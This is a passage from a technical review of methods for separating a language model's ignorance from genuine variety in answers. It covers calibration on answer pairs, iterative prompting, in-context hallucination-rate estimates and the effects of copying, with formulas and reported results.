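1. Raise every variance estimate below $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
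2. For each question, divide the product $(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)$ by this adjusted variance.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the average of these ratios, and call it $\gamma$.

If the variance estimates are right, the true average ratio is at most 1. If a model reports a variance of 0.04 for coins on which its squared error is really 0.16, the average is 4. So $\gamma$ is the factor by which to multiply the variances, and the corrected interval is

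$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma \,\max\{\hat V, \varepsilon\}}{\beta}}$$

With $\gamma = 4$, the interval is twice as wide as it would be using the model's own estimates alone. By Theorem 4.6, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the choice of held-out pairs, at most a fraction $\beta$ of new questions have a true probability outside the interval. The proof uses only Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/\beta$ times its average at most a fraction $\beta$ of the time. It assumes that the new questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but nothing about the model or how the true probabilities vary.

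The floor $\varepsilon$ is there because a variance estimate near zero would make the ratio enormous. Its size matters a great deal in practice. The simplest way to get the confidence limit is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a safety margin of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\alpha)}{N}}$$

to the observed average. With a million pairs, $\varepsilon = 0.02^2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is 6.1, on a quantity that should be about 1. For the model's most confident predictions, that would widen a 95% interval from about ±9 percentage points to ±24. Johnson's group also tried a newer method, which tests candidate values of the average by betting against them, and got considerably tighter limits.

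They demonstrated the procedure with these settings on the toy problem that had misled the ensemble, comparing five values of the floor. With $\varepsilon = 0.001^2$, small errors in the variance estimates made $\gamma$ very large and the intervals very pessimistic. With $\varepsilon = 0.5^2$, the floor exceeded every variance the model estimated, so the interval had the same width everywhere, regardless of the model's estimates. The guarantee holds for any floor fixed in advance, but many of the intervals that satisfy it are useless.

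This guarantee is also weaker than the one for a calibrated model, because it averages over all questions. With $\beta = 0.05$, the failures could all fall among the 5% of questions on which the model is most confident, where a user would least expect them. One can compute a separate $\gamma$ for each range of predictions, but each range then needs its own large set of pairs.

### Why one answer per question could not do this

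Barber's *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* proves that, with single answers, intervals like these cannot be both narrow and free of assumptions. Suppose a procedure produces valid 95% intervals for the chance of heads, whatever the coins are like. In one world, every coin is fair. In another, half of the coins have two heads and the other half have two tails. In the second world, the interval must contain 1 for a two-headed coin and 0 for a two-tailed coin at least 95% of the time. As with the numbered coins, single flips look the same in both worlds, so the procedure's intervals for fair coins must also contain the result of the next flip at least 95% of the time.

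An interval that contains both 0 and 1 contains every possible probability. Barber calculates that a valid 95% interval has an average length of at least 0.95 for fair coins and at least 0.75 for coins that land heads 10% of the time. These limits do not depend on the sample size.

The theorem assumes that no coin appears twice, so it does not apply to pairs, which would immediately distinguish the two worlds. Johnson and colleagues interpret the single-answer result to mean that one answer per question reveals only the average of $p$, so an interval has to allow for the most extreme distribution with that average. Two answers also reveal the average of $p^2$. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that $k$ answers reveal only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^k$. If so, no assumption-free method using only pairs could do much better than Theorem 4.6.

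With enough held-out pairs and a small enough floor, the interval can become arbitrarily narrow for a model that correctly predicts 50% for fair coins and gives zero variance. If a model can't distinguish coins with a 90% chance of heads from coins with a 10% chance, the interval stays wide however many pairs are used. It should, because the model's predictions leave each coin's chance of heads uncertain.

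### What more than two answers add

In a December 2024 preprint, Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the target from a variance to a whole distribution. Their models output a mix of probabilities for each question, such as a 50% chance that the true probability is 90% and a 50% chance that it is 10%. Such a model is higher-order calibrated if the mix matches the distribution of true probabilities across the questions it treats alike. With $k$ answers per question, one can partly check this by comparing the predicted frequency of each possible tally of answers with its frequency in held-out data.

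Extra answers can tighten an interval considerably. For the coins with a 90% or 10% chance of heads, the 95% interval from two flips per coin was ±179 percentage points. The same kind of inequality with the average fourth power of the error, which takes four flips per coin to estimate, gives ±85 points. Ten flips give ±54, and it takes 14 before the interval excludes any probability. However, this inequality wastes most of the information in the flips. With enough coins, four flips per coin are enough to show that only two values are possible, here 10% and 90%, as with the two styles of writing about π.

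The correction works on an ordinary model after training. In the X-ray example, one groups all scans for which the model predicts, say, a 60% to 65% chance that the bone needs a cast. One then asks $k$ doctors about each scan in a held-out sample from the group and records the share who say yes for each scan. The collection of shares replaces the model's single prediction for every scan in the group. The average entropy of the shares (a measure of how unpredictable an answer is) estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

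With few answers, this estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is too low. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, but two flips give the same result half the time, which makes the outcome look certain. The entropy of the observed shares therefore averages only 0.35 with two flips, and 0.64 with ten.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces in which ten people each labelled the emotion. On CIFAR-10H they sorted the images into 100 groups by the model's favourite label and its probability, and used half of the images for the correction. On FER+ they also trained networks directly on sets of answers. The table shows the average error in the estimated aleatoric entropy:

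| Answers per image | CIFAR-10H, corrected afterwards | FER+, corrected afterwards | FER+, trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 3 | – | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | – | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.158 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 | – |
| 50 | 0.026 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10H, an ensemble scored 0.308 and an Epinet 0.307, no worse than the correction with two answers. Much of the apparent weakness of pairs here probably comes from measuring uncertainty by the entropy of two-answer tallies. Pairs are enough for measures based on variance, but for entropy the number of answers the theory requires grows roughly 24-fold for each tenfold gain in precision.

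The lowest errors in the table make the correction look somewhat more accurate than it is. The FER+ reference is itself a tally of ten people's labels, so a correction that uses ten labels per image has about the same sampling noise as the reference, and the two biases cancel. The same applies to a correction that uses 50 answers per image on CIFAR-10H.

Correcting the estimates afterwards worked better than training on several answers, and it used far fewer images with multiple labels. But the networks trained on several answers also became slightly more accurate, at about 82% against 80%, and the two methods grouped the images differently, so the comparison is rough.

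The theoretical guarantee also requires far more data than the experiments used. For the predicted distribution of tallies to be within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence, yes-or-no questions with two answers require about 1,000 questions per group. With ten labels and ten answers, there are 92,378 possible tallies, and the requirement rises to about 13 million images per group. The CIFAR-10H experiment had an average of 50 images per group.

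### Recalibrating the prediction and its variance together

Sorting questions into groups is awkward because someone has to choose the groups. Without groups, there is nothing to average over, because most models output continuous numbers and hardly any two questions get exactly the same prediction and variance. Without further structure, the worst-case error of any estimate of the second-order calibration error need not shrink as the data grow. In May 2026, Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify proposed adding a little random noise to the model's outputs instead of grouping the questions.

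Their measure of miscalibration has two parts. Let $m$ be the predicted probability of a yes and $\sigma^2$ the reported variance, so that the model implicitly predicts two yeses with probability $m^2 + \sigma^2$. Among questions with the same outputs, let $\eta_1$ be the actual frequency of a yes and $\eta_2$ the actual frequency of two yeses. The error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_2 = \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_1 - m| + \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_2 - (m^2 + \sigma^2)|$$

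The noise is drawn from a hyperbolic secant distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on a setting $h$. Adding it blends each question with others that have similar outputs, so $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ become very smooth functions of the noisy outputs. Polynomials approximate such functions with an error that shrinks exponentially as the degree rises. One can therefore fit one polynomial to the first answers $y_1$ and another to the products $y_1 y_2$, and compute the calibration error from the two fits.

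With $n$ pairs, the expected error of this estimate is at most of order $\log^{3/2} n / \sqrt n$. No method can do better than order $1/\sqrt n$ in the worst case, and Ciosek and colleagues do not know whether the extra logarithmic factor is necessary. Grouping with a fixed number of groups also achieves order $1/\sqrt n$, so adding noise removes the need to choose groups but does not improve the rate.

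The same two curves can be used to correct the estimates, a method the paper calls second-order Platt scaling. Ordinary Platt scaling passes a model's probabilities through a curve fitted to held-out answers. The second-order version replaces $m$ with the fitted $\eta_1$ and $\sigma^2$ with $\eta_2 - \eta_1^2$, after limiting $\eta_2$ to possible values. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of yes and a variance of 0.02, but on held-out questions with similar outputs, a single answer is yes 50% of the time and both answers in a pair are yes 41% of the time. The corrected variance is 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16. The corrected variance can never be negative, and the remaining calibration error shrinks at the same rate as before.

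All of this applies to the noisy model, so that is the one to deploy. The noise typically shifts a mid-range probability by about 10 percentage points at $h = 1/16$ and by 2.5 at $h = 1/64$. The paper suggests choosing the largest $h$ that does not noticeably harm performance. Smaller values disturb the model less but need more complicated polynomials. At $h = 1/16$ with 50,000 pairs, the theory prescribes a degree of about 440, which gives almost 200,000 coefficients. Ciosek's group used a somewhat different regression in the experiments, with a degree of at most 44, so the proof does not strictly cover those experiments.

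The practical version still worked well on simulated data. Its error fell roughly as $n^{-0.7}$, faster than with grouping or local averaging. In another test, the researchers trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 examples, so its variance estimates had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. Correcting the estimates with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced $\mathrm{CE}_2$ from 0.37 to 0.04.

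A simulated clinic shows why the size of the variance can matter as well as the ranking. Some borderline patients had a true probability near 50%, while others belonged to hidden subtypes with probabilities near 12% or 88%. Only patients in the hidden subtypes benefited from a costly specialist opinion. The uncorrected model ranked the patients correctly, but it estimated the variance for the hidden subtypes at about 0.06 instead of the true 0.145 or so. This made the expected benefit of referral too low, so a modest threshold excluded nearly all of these patients. Using the corrected scores worked almost as well as knowing the true probabilities. Correcting only $m$ led to almost no referrals, because both kinds of patient had the same average probability.

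The last experiment used real labels from 20 workers on each of 300 items about the weather. The goal was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. With 5% of the items audited, using the corrected scores found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items, compared with 30.9 for a correction of $m$ alone and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. But the researchers simulated the model's outputs and arranged them so that neither $m$ nor the variance was informative without the other. The experiment therefore confirms that the method can exploit such a pattern, but it doesn't measure how often real models produce one.

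### From yes-or-no questions to text

Johnson and colleagues point out that a question with many possible answers can be split into yes-or-no questions, one for each answer. This is practical for ten image labels but fails for sentences, because the product identity requires answers that recur. "Sure, that's six" is a very short reply, and its source has only 441 sentences, yet the π model predicted that both answers would be this reply in only about one of every 3,700 pairs for digits like the 2,506th. Two experts who each write a paragraph will practically never write the same one.

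The intervals are also too wide for such small probabilities. With a floor of $0.02^2$, the 95% interval is at least about ±9 points unless $\gamma$ falls below 1, and the probability of a typical sentence is far smaller than that. Held-out pairs therefore cannot certify $C$ for a particular sentence as they can a predicted chance of heads.

One could instead ask yes-or-no questions about content, such as whether an answer says that the digit is even. Two experts' answers would then often agree, and all of these methods would apply. But the model would have to supply the claim's total probability over all its wordings, and a person or program would have to judge what each answer means. Scoring exact text avoids that judgement but is much harder to check.

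## Showing an ordinary language model its own answer

The text used to train nearly all language models rarely contains two independent answers to the same question. Three methods from 2024 try to do without such pairs of answers. Each adds an answer or some worked examples to an ordinary model's prompt and measures how the model's predictions change.

All three methods assume that the model uses what is in the prompt as evidence of what the source would say. Pair training enforces this because giving the first answer too much or too little weight increases the loss. Ordinary training has no such correction, so a model might copy an answer just because text often repeats itself, or stick to its own guess even when it lacks the relevant information.

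### Repeating a prompt with the next word filled in

The In-Context Learning Test works on single tokens. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, introduced it in the same month as the pair-training paper. (Gustaf Ahdritz also led the later work on higher-order calibration.) They illustrate the problem with a Swedish lake. A model that is unsure what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact, but one that is unsure what follows "Vänern is" may just be allowing for many reasonable sentences. The test has four steps:

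1. Take the model's most probable next tokens for a prompt.
2. For each candidate, build a longer text that contains the prompt with the candidate filled in, then a marker that begins a new document, then the prompt again without the candidate.
3. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token.
4. Keep the lowest entropy found for any candidate.

This lowest entropy takes the place of the trained second-answer probability. Entropy is measured in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a choice among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3. Suppose the model is split evenly among four countries, giving an entropy of 2 bits. If it reads "Sweden" in the first document and then gives Sweden 97% and the other three countries 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. In this test, such a drop counts as a sign of missing knowledge, while entropy that stays near 2 bits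 whatever the hint counts as a sign of real variety in the text.

The result applies to the gap in the sentence rather than to any particular answer. If a model adopts "Norway" as readily as "Sweden", both hints get the same score, so the test can flag a guess but can't help choose a better one.

Ahdritz's group first checked that a transformer can learn to use hints selectively. They invented questions made of bits, each with a one-bit answer, and used the first bit to mark the question's type. Questions of one type had a fixed answer that a model could memorise, while the answer to the other type was chosen at random each time. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on sequences of these questions, then showed it a question with an answer as a hint. In the examples they report, the model gave both possible answers about the same probability before seeing the hint. The hint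 shifted it towards the given answer, even a wrong one, when the question was of the fixed type, but had no effect when the question was of the random type.

This is a limited test of ordinary models because the training sequences sometimes contained the same question twice, each time with an answer. The model had in effect trained on pairs. The result supports the reasoning behind pair training, but it doesn't show that a model learns the same behavior from web pages.

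To decide which uncertain tokens in real text were knowable, the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, they labelled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model was about equally unsure, they labelled it aleatoric. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric one. Guessing would score 0.5. The baseline uses the smaller model's original entropy.

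| Model tested | Larger model | Original entropy in bits | AUC of the test | AUC of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 2 to 3 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 3 to 4 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 2 to 3 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 3 to 4 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 2 to 3 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Pythia, three sizes | Pythia 12B | 2 to 3 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.54–0.60 |

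The test clearly does better than chance on the LLaMA models, but not by much. With the 65B model as the judge, it sorted 66% to 68% of LLaMA 7B's tokens correctly, in a set with equal numbers of each kind and no borderline cases. A simple linear classifier that the researchers trained on LLaMA 7B's internal activations reached an AUC of 0.93 on the same task. So the model contains far more information about what is knowable than its reaction to a hint shows.

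Some of the test's apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The test often disagreed with the labels where the larger model also lacked a fact. For example, one prompt breaks off just after a man's birth date and the digit 2, presumably partway through his date of death. The larger model was unsure how to continue, so the uncertainty was labeled aleatoric. But a date of death is a fact, so the test was arguably right to treat the uncertainty as ignorance.

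The test failed on every size of Pythia that the researchers tried. These models tended to repeat the earlier text word for word whatever the prompt, so their entropy fell for both kinds of token. The researchers found no clear cause, but they suspect that the markers between documents are responsible. LLaMA has separate markers for the beginning and end of a document, while Pythia has only an end marker. When the researchers removed the marker from the test on LLaMA 7B, the AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

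The marker matters because it makes the hint look like a separate document. Within a single document, a repeated sentence is likely to continue as it did before, whether or not it states a fact. Two documents about the same lake should agree on the country, but their authors choose their words separately. The marker therefore partly substitutes for the independent answers used in pair training.

Another variation suggests that copying contributes to the score even on LLaMA. When the researchers replaced the likely candidates with ten random tokens, the AUC fell only to 0.61, although random tokens should have little effect on a model that uses hints as evidence.

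### Asking again after an earlier answer

Iterative prompting extends the idea to whole answers. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed it in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (NeurIPS 2024). The prompt gives the question, states one answer to it, and asks the question again.

They first repeated a wrong answer many times in the prompt. When they asked for the capital of the UK, the model still favoured London however often the prompt named Paris. When they asked for the national instrument of Ireland, the model gave substantial probability to the uilleann pipes as well as to the harp, which is the correct answer. Repeating the pipes in the prompt soon drove the probability of the harp to nearly zero. When a question had several correct answers, repeating one still left the others with a fair share of the probability.

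They turned this behaviour into a score using mutual information, which measures how much one answer helps to predict another. For the coins with a 90% or 10% chance of heads, seeing the first flip lowers the average loss on the second from 0.69 to 0.47. The difference, 0.22, is the mutual information between the two flips. For fair coins, the mutual information is zero.

Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ at first, and $q(b \mid a)$ the probability that it gives $b$ once the prompt contains $a$. The second of these replaces the trained second-answer probability. Together they define a joint distribution over two answers, with mutual information

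$$I = \sum_{a,b} q(a)\,q(b \mid a)\,\ln \frac{q(b \mid a)}{q_2(b)}, \qquad q_2(b) = \sum_{a} q(a)\,q(b \mid a)$$

Here $q_2(b)$ is the average probability of $b$ as the second answer. The score is zero if the earlier answer makes no difference.

The following table works this out for questions with two candidate answers, A and B:

| | Known fact | Unknown fact | Two valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
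| Probability of A at first | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of A after A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Probability of A after B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the first answer | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

For the unknown fact, the two matching pairs have a probability of 0.475 each and the two conflicting pairs 0.025 each, so

$$I = 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.5} = 0.610 - 0.115 \approx 0.49$$

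Entropy, which here uses natural logarithms, is the same for the unknown fact and the question with two valid answers. Mutual information separates them.

In practice nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the score has to be estimated from samples. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the procedure as follows:

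1. Sample several answers and record their probabilities.
2. Put each answer into the prompt in turn and record the new probability of every sampled answer.
3. Group answers with the same meaning and add up their probabilities.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1 over the groups.
5. Compute the mutual information of the resulting distribution.

With $\hat\mu(i,t)$ for the estimated probability of group $i$ followed by group $t$, and $\hat\mu^{\otimes}(i,t)$ for what it would be if the two were independent, the estimate is

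$$\hat I = \sum_{i,t} \hat\mu(i,t)\, \ln \frac{\hat\mu(i,t) + \gamma_1}{\hat\mu^{\otimes}(i,t) + \gamma_2}$$

The small constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ prevent division by zero. Ten different answers require 100 conditional probabilities, so the method takes far more computation than scoring one answer twice. If all the samples fall into one group, the estimate is exactly zero, regardless of how much seeing a different answer would change the model's output.

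### What a high or low score proves

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues prove that the mutual information is a lower bound on the model's error. They measure this error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(q \,\|\, p)$, which is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over answers drawn from the model. The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities match the source's and positive otherwise.

The proof assumes that the source would answer the same way whatever earlier answer the prompt mentions. The source's probability for a pair is then $p(a)\,p(b)$, and the error of the model's joint distribution splits into three parts:

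$$D\big(q(a)\,q(b \mid a) \,\big\|\, p(a)\,p(b)\big) = I + D(q \,\|\, p) + D(q_2 \,\|\, p)$$

None of the parts can be negative, so the total error is at least $I$. This holds for any model, calibrated or not, but the limit that $C$ gives on hallucinations requires calibration on pairs.

But a lower bound can only show that something is wrong. A model that gives a false answer 98% of the time, whatever the prompt contains, has the same numbers as the known fact in the table and the same score of zero. So a mutual information near zero gives no guarantee, unlike a $C$ near 1 from a calibrated model.

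The bound also covers the error in the pair of answers, not in the first answer alone. Suppose that a question has two equally common valid answers and that the model correctly gives each 50% at first. If it then has a 95% chance of repeating whichever answer the prompt contains, its score is 0.49, the same as for the unknown fact. The error is real, but it lies entirely in the model's reaction to the prompt, which pair training would have penalised.

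The mutual information also gives one number for the whole question, whereas $C$ scores a particular claim. That number is enough to decide whether to abstain, but not to choose an answer.

### Results on questions and on code

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues tested the score with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and AmbigQA. They also used the lexical database WordNet to create questions with many correct answers, and mixed these into the two collections. They compared the score with the probability of the model's most likely answer, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary. On TriviaQA and AmbigQA alone, the score only tied with semantic entropy. It did better on the mixed sets, where answers often varied without being wrong.

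Later tests have been less favourable. Sharma and David adapted both methods to computer programs, using problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They sampled five programs per problem and grouped those that behaved alike, tracing them with symbols in place of actual inputs to check. A useful uncertainty score should be lower when a program passes more of its tests, so the two should have a strong negative correlation. On easy problems with GPT-3.5, the correlation was −0.22 for mutual information and −0.56 for the entropy method. With Salesforce's older, weaker CodeGen, the figures were −0.17 and −0.24.

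Sharma and David suggest that mutual information helped little because the problems were unambiguous. Their treatment of length may also have contributed. The programs averaged about 200 tokens, and their raw probabilities were too small for the computer to handle, so the researchers divided each log-probability by the program's length. If seeing an earlier program raises the log-probability of a 200-token program by 10, the program becomes 22,000 times as probable, but after the division it appears only 5% more probable. Dividing by length would therefore hide much of the dependence that the method is supposed to detect.

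A test on ambiguous questions should suit the method better. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, used AmbigQA, more than half of whose questions are ambiguous, along with TriviaQA and NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts. They drew ten samples per question and measured how well each score ranked wrong answers for rejection. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

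| Score | AmbigQA | TriviaQA | NCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information from iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.204 | −0.160 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.641 | 0.086 |
| Highest probability of any sampled answer | 0.483 | 0.738 | 0.444 |
| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.753 | 0.476 |

(CoCoA combines the model's confidence in its top answer with how much the samples differ from that answer.) The NCQA column is weak evidence, because the model got only eight of the 100 test questions wrong. But mutual information was also practically useless on AmbigQA, which has about 2,000 questions in the evaluation. A bad threshold can't explain this, because the researchers trained a small network to turn each score into a prediction of error.

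One possible reason is that an answer can reveal what an ambiguous question means. One AmbigQA question is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are accepted answers. Two people who answer separately may read the question differently. But a model that sees "anagram" in its prompt can infer that the question is about wordplay and answer accordingly. Its second answer then depends on the first even if it knows both meanings, and the scoring method treats that dependence as ignorance.

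Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that their finding agrees with an earlier one. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report that existing uncertainty scores fell to nearly random performance on questions with several correct answers. They collected such questions and estimated how often each answer should occur. For example, when the task is to name one component of the fire triangle, the estimates are 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen.

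Tomov and colleagues also prove that, as in the coin example, no function of the model's answer probabilities alone can separate ignorance from variety. This proof doesn't rule out iterative prompting, which also uses the model's probabilities after it is shown an earlier answer. These later probabilities could in principle contain the missing information, as they do in a pair-trained model, so the poor results suggest that an ordinary model's probabilities don't change in the way the method needs.

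### Letting the model invent more examples

The third method applies when a prompt teaches a task by example, as when it lists news items with their topics and then asks for the topic of a new one. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, estimate how often the model's answers to the new item will be hallucinations. Instead of showing the model its answer, they let it continue the list of examples:

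1. The model invents further items with their labels, which the program adds to the prompt.
2. With this longer prompt, the model gives a set of answers to the new item. The program records their log-probabilities and sets a threshold below which only a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of them fall.
3. With the original prompt, the model gives another set of answers to the same item.
4. The program scores this second set with the longer prompt and counts the answers that fall below the threshold.
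5. It repeats the process with newly invented examples and averages the shares.

The average is the posterior hallucination rate. The probability of an answer after the invented examples takes the place of the trained second-answer probability.

Suppose the original examples fit two rules equally well, and the rules give the new item different labels. The invented examples will follow one rule or the other, which determines the right label in that imagined case. Answers to the original prompt will split evenly between the two labels, so about half will conflict with the invented examples each time, giving a hallucination rate of 50%. If the original examples fit only one rule, the invented ones add no information and the rate is close to zero.

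The Bayesian justification assumes that the examples follow a hidden rule, and that the model predicts as if it were averaging over all the rules that might apply, weighted by how well each fits the examples. If so, when the model invents a long enough list of examples, it is in effect picking one of the plausible rules at random. A theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that the list then determines the model's predictions as well as the rule would.

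Jesson and colleagues first tested the method on artificial curve-fitting problems, where they knew the true rule and had trained a model specifically for the task. The estimated hallucination rate closely followed the true one when the prompt held few examples, but it was generally too low and became less accurate as the number of examples grew.

They then tested Llama-2-7B on six language tasks, with 2 to 32 examples in the prompt. They had the model generate only five more examples per run and repeated the process ten times. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.75, which accepts only the most probable answers, the estimate tracked the actual error rate on judging the sentiment of film reviews, separating subjective from objective sentences, and sorting news by topic. It diverged on the other three tasks, where the model did little better than guessing. In those, the model had to judge whether two medical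 questions meant the same thing or whether one sentence followed from another.

This failure matters because a warning is most useful where the model does badly, but it follows from the method. Invented examples show what the model would predict if it saw more examples of the same kind. If the model can't learn the task, more examples won't bring its predictions closer to the truth. The researchers also calculated a rate by adding real examples instead of invented ones. The estimate agreed with this rate on all six tasks, including those on which the model did little better than guessing.

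*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same Bayesian assumption but measures uncertainty by entropy. The aleatoric part is the entropy the answer would still have if the rule were known, averaged over the rules that fit the examples. The rest of the total is epistemic. For a single flip of a coin whose chance of heads is either 90% or 10%, the total is 0.69, of which 0.33 is aleatoric and 0.37 is epistemic (the figures are rounded). The mutual information between two flips was only 0.22, because one flip does not fully reveal which coin it is. A score based on two answers can therefore underestimate epistemic uncertainty even if the model responds perfectly to the first answer.

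### Testing whether a model learns from its own guesses

One can partly check the Bayesian assumption without knowing any true answers. If it holds, a model's prediction should stay the same, on average, after it sees an answer it generated itself. Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. If it then predicts an 82% chance of heads after generating heads and 18% after generating tails, the average is still 50%. If it predicts 82% after heads and 40% after tails, the average is 61%, so its predicted chance of heads has risen without any new information. Statisticians call a sequence of predictions without such drift a martingale.

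In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to language models. They found drift on several artificial tasks and concluded that the models do not, in general, reason in a Bayesian way. Jesson and colleagues reply that the tests are strict and that the Bayesian view is still useful in practice, which their three successful tasks support. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the tests and describes a procedure that stabilises a model's predictions, so one can again treat them as a coherent Bayesian reasoner's.

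The same check works for iterative prompting, where the average second-answer probability $q_2$ should equal the first-answer probability $q$. But passing it doesn't show that the model is using the earlier answer correctly. Suppose a model first gives heads a 50% chance, then always repeats the flip in its prompt. It gives heads a 100% chance after heads and 0% after tails, which averages to 50%, so there is no drift. The model is coherent, but it behaves as if every coin had two heads or two tails, and its mutual information would be 0.69, the maximum, even if all the coins were fair.

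## Other reasons why a second answer may follow the first

A model that repeats whatever coin flip result its prompt contains may still have learned that the coin is fair. An ordinary model whose second answer follows the first may lack knowledge, but it may also be copying repeated text, relying on information in the prompt, or staying consistent with its earlier statement.

### Copying repeated text

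Transformers learn to copy because text repeats itself. Some of their components, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. After the sequence A, B, …, A, an induction head raises the probability of B. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes training text by how often tokens recur and how reliably the same token follows them each time. When repetition is reliable, copying helps the model predict the text, whether or not the text states any facts.

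*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect with the same comparison that self-cheating uses, scoring a text before and after it appears in the prompt. The texts were faulty commands to software tools, and each appeared in the prompt with the resulting error message. This raised the faulty command's log-probability by an average of 17.38 in six small chat models. Its share of the probability among four candidate commands rose from 6% to 54%, so the models came to favor it even though the prompt showed that it had failed.

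To separate copying from the reaction to the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83% of the rise remained. Some of that remainder may come from inference rather than copying, since a recorded command is weak evidence that somebody thought it sensible. But replacing the command with a description of the mistake removed 76% of the rise, so the exact wording clearly matters a lot. An instruction not to repeat failed commands didn't help.

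The largest of these models had only 1.7 billion parameters. Within one family, the copying part of the rise fell from 21.7 at 135 million parameters to 11.7 at 1.7 billion, but even the smaller rise multiplies a command's probability by more than 100,000. A straight-line fit to the total effect reaches zero at 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate.

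Copying inflates apparent ignorance, and it does so most for improbable answers. Suppose a model's first prediction is exactly right, but after seeing an answer it copies the whole text 10% of the time and otherwise predicts as before. $C$ should be 1 in every row of this table:

| Probability of the answer at first | Probability after a copy | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
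| 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1001 | 0.001 |

A multiple-choice test would hardly reveal the problem, but a known fact with fifty possible wordings would look like a guess.

Pair training should remove the habit of copying, because independent answers seldom repeat each other word for word, but the penalty for copying is small. With fifty equally likely wordings, copying 10% of the time raises the loss on the second answer from 3.91 to 3.98. Copying 0.23% of the time lowers $C$ from 1 to 0.9 but raises the loss by only about 0.0001, and $C$ is even more sensitive to copying when answers are longer. The π model was trained only on pairs, whereas a large model would start pair training with a strong copying habit, and fine-tuning might leave enough of it to distort the score.

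Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that a repeated passage becomes more probable with each cycle, both when a model drifts into repetition and when its prompt consists of repetitive examples. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers a partly statistical explanation. In one artificial task, the researchers made one training example in 1,000 an endless loop. Once a generated sequence had looped for a while, the model became almost certain to continue the loop.

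A model that has seen text repeat many times can correctly infer that the repetition will continue. If about one sequence in a thousand is an endless loop, and the rest return to the start half of the time, a sequence that has returned ten times in a row is about as likely to be a loop as an ordinary sequence. The model has learned something about the document without learning anything about the world. It can make the same inference from prompts that state a wrong answer dozens of times, like those in the first experiments on iterative prompting.

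### Relying on whatever the prompt says

A model may also take a statement in its prompt as true, whatever the wording. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026; first posted in August 2025) tested this with 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, both of which supply passages that contain the answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible but misleading versions of these passages. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the accurate one and 15 with the misleading one.

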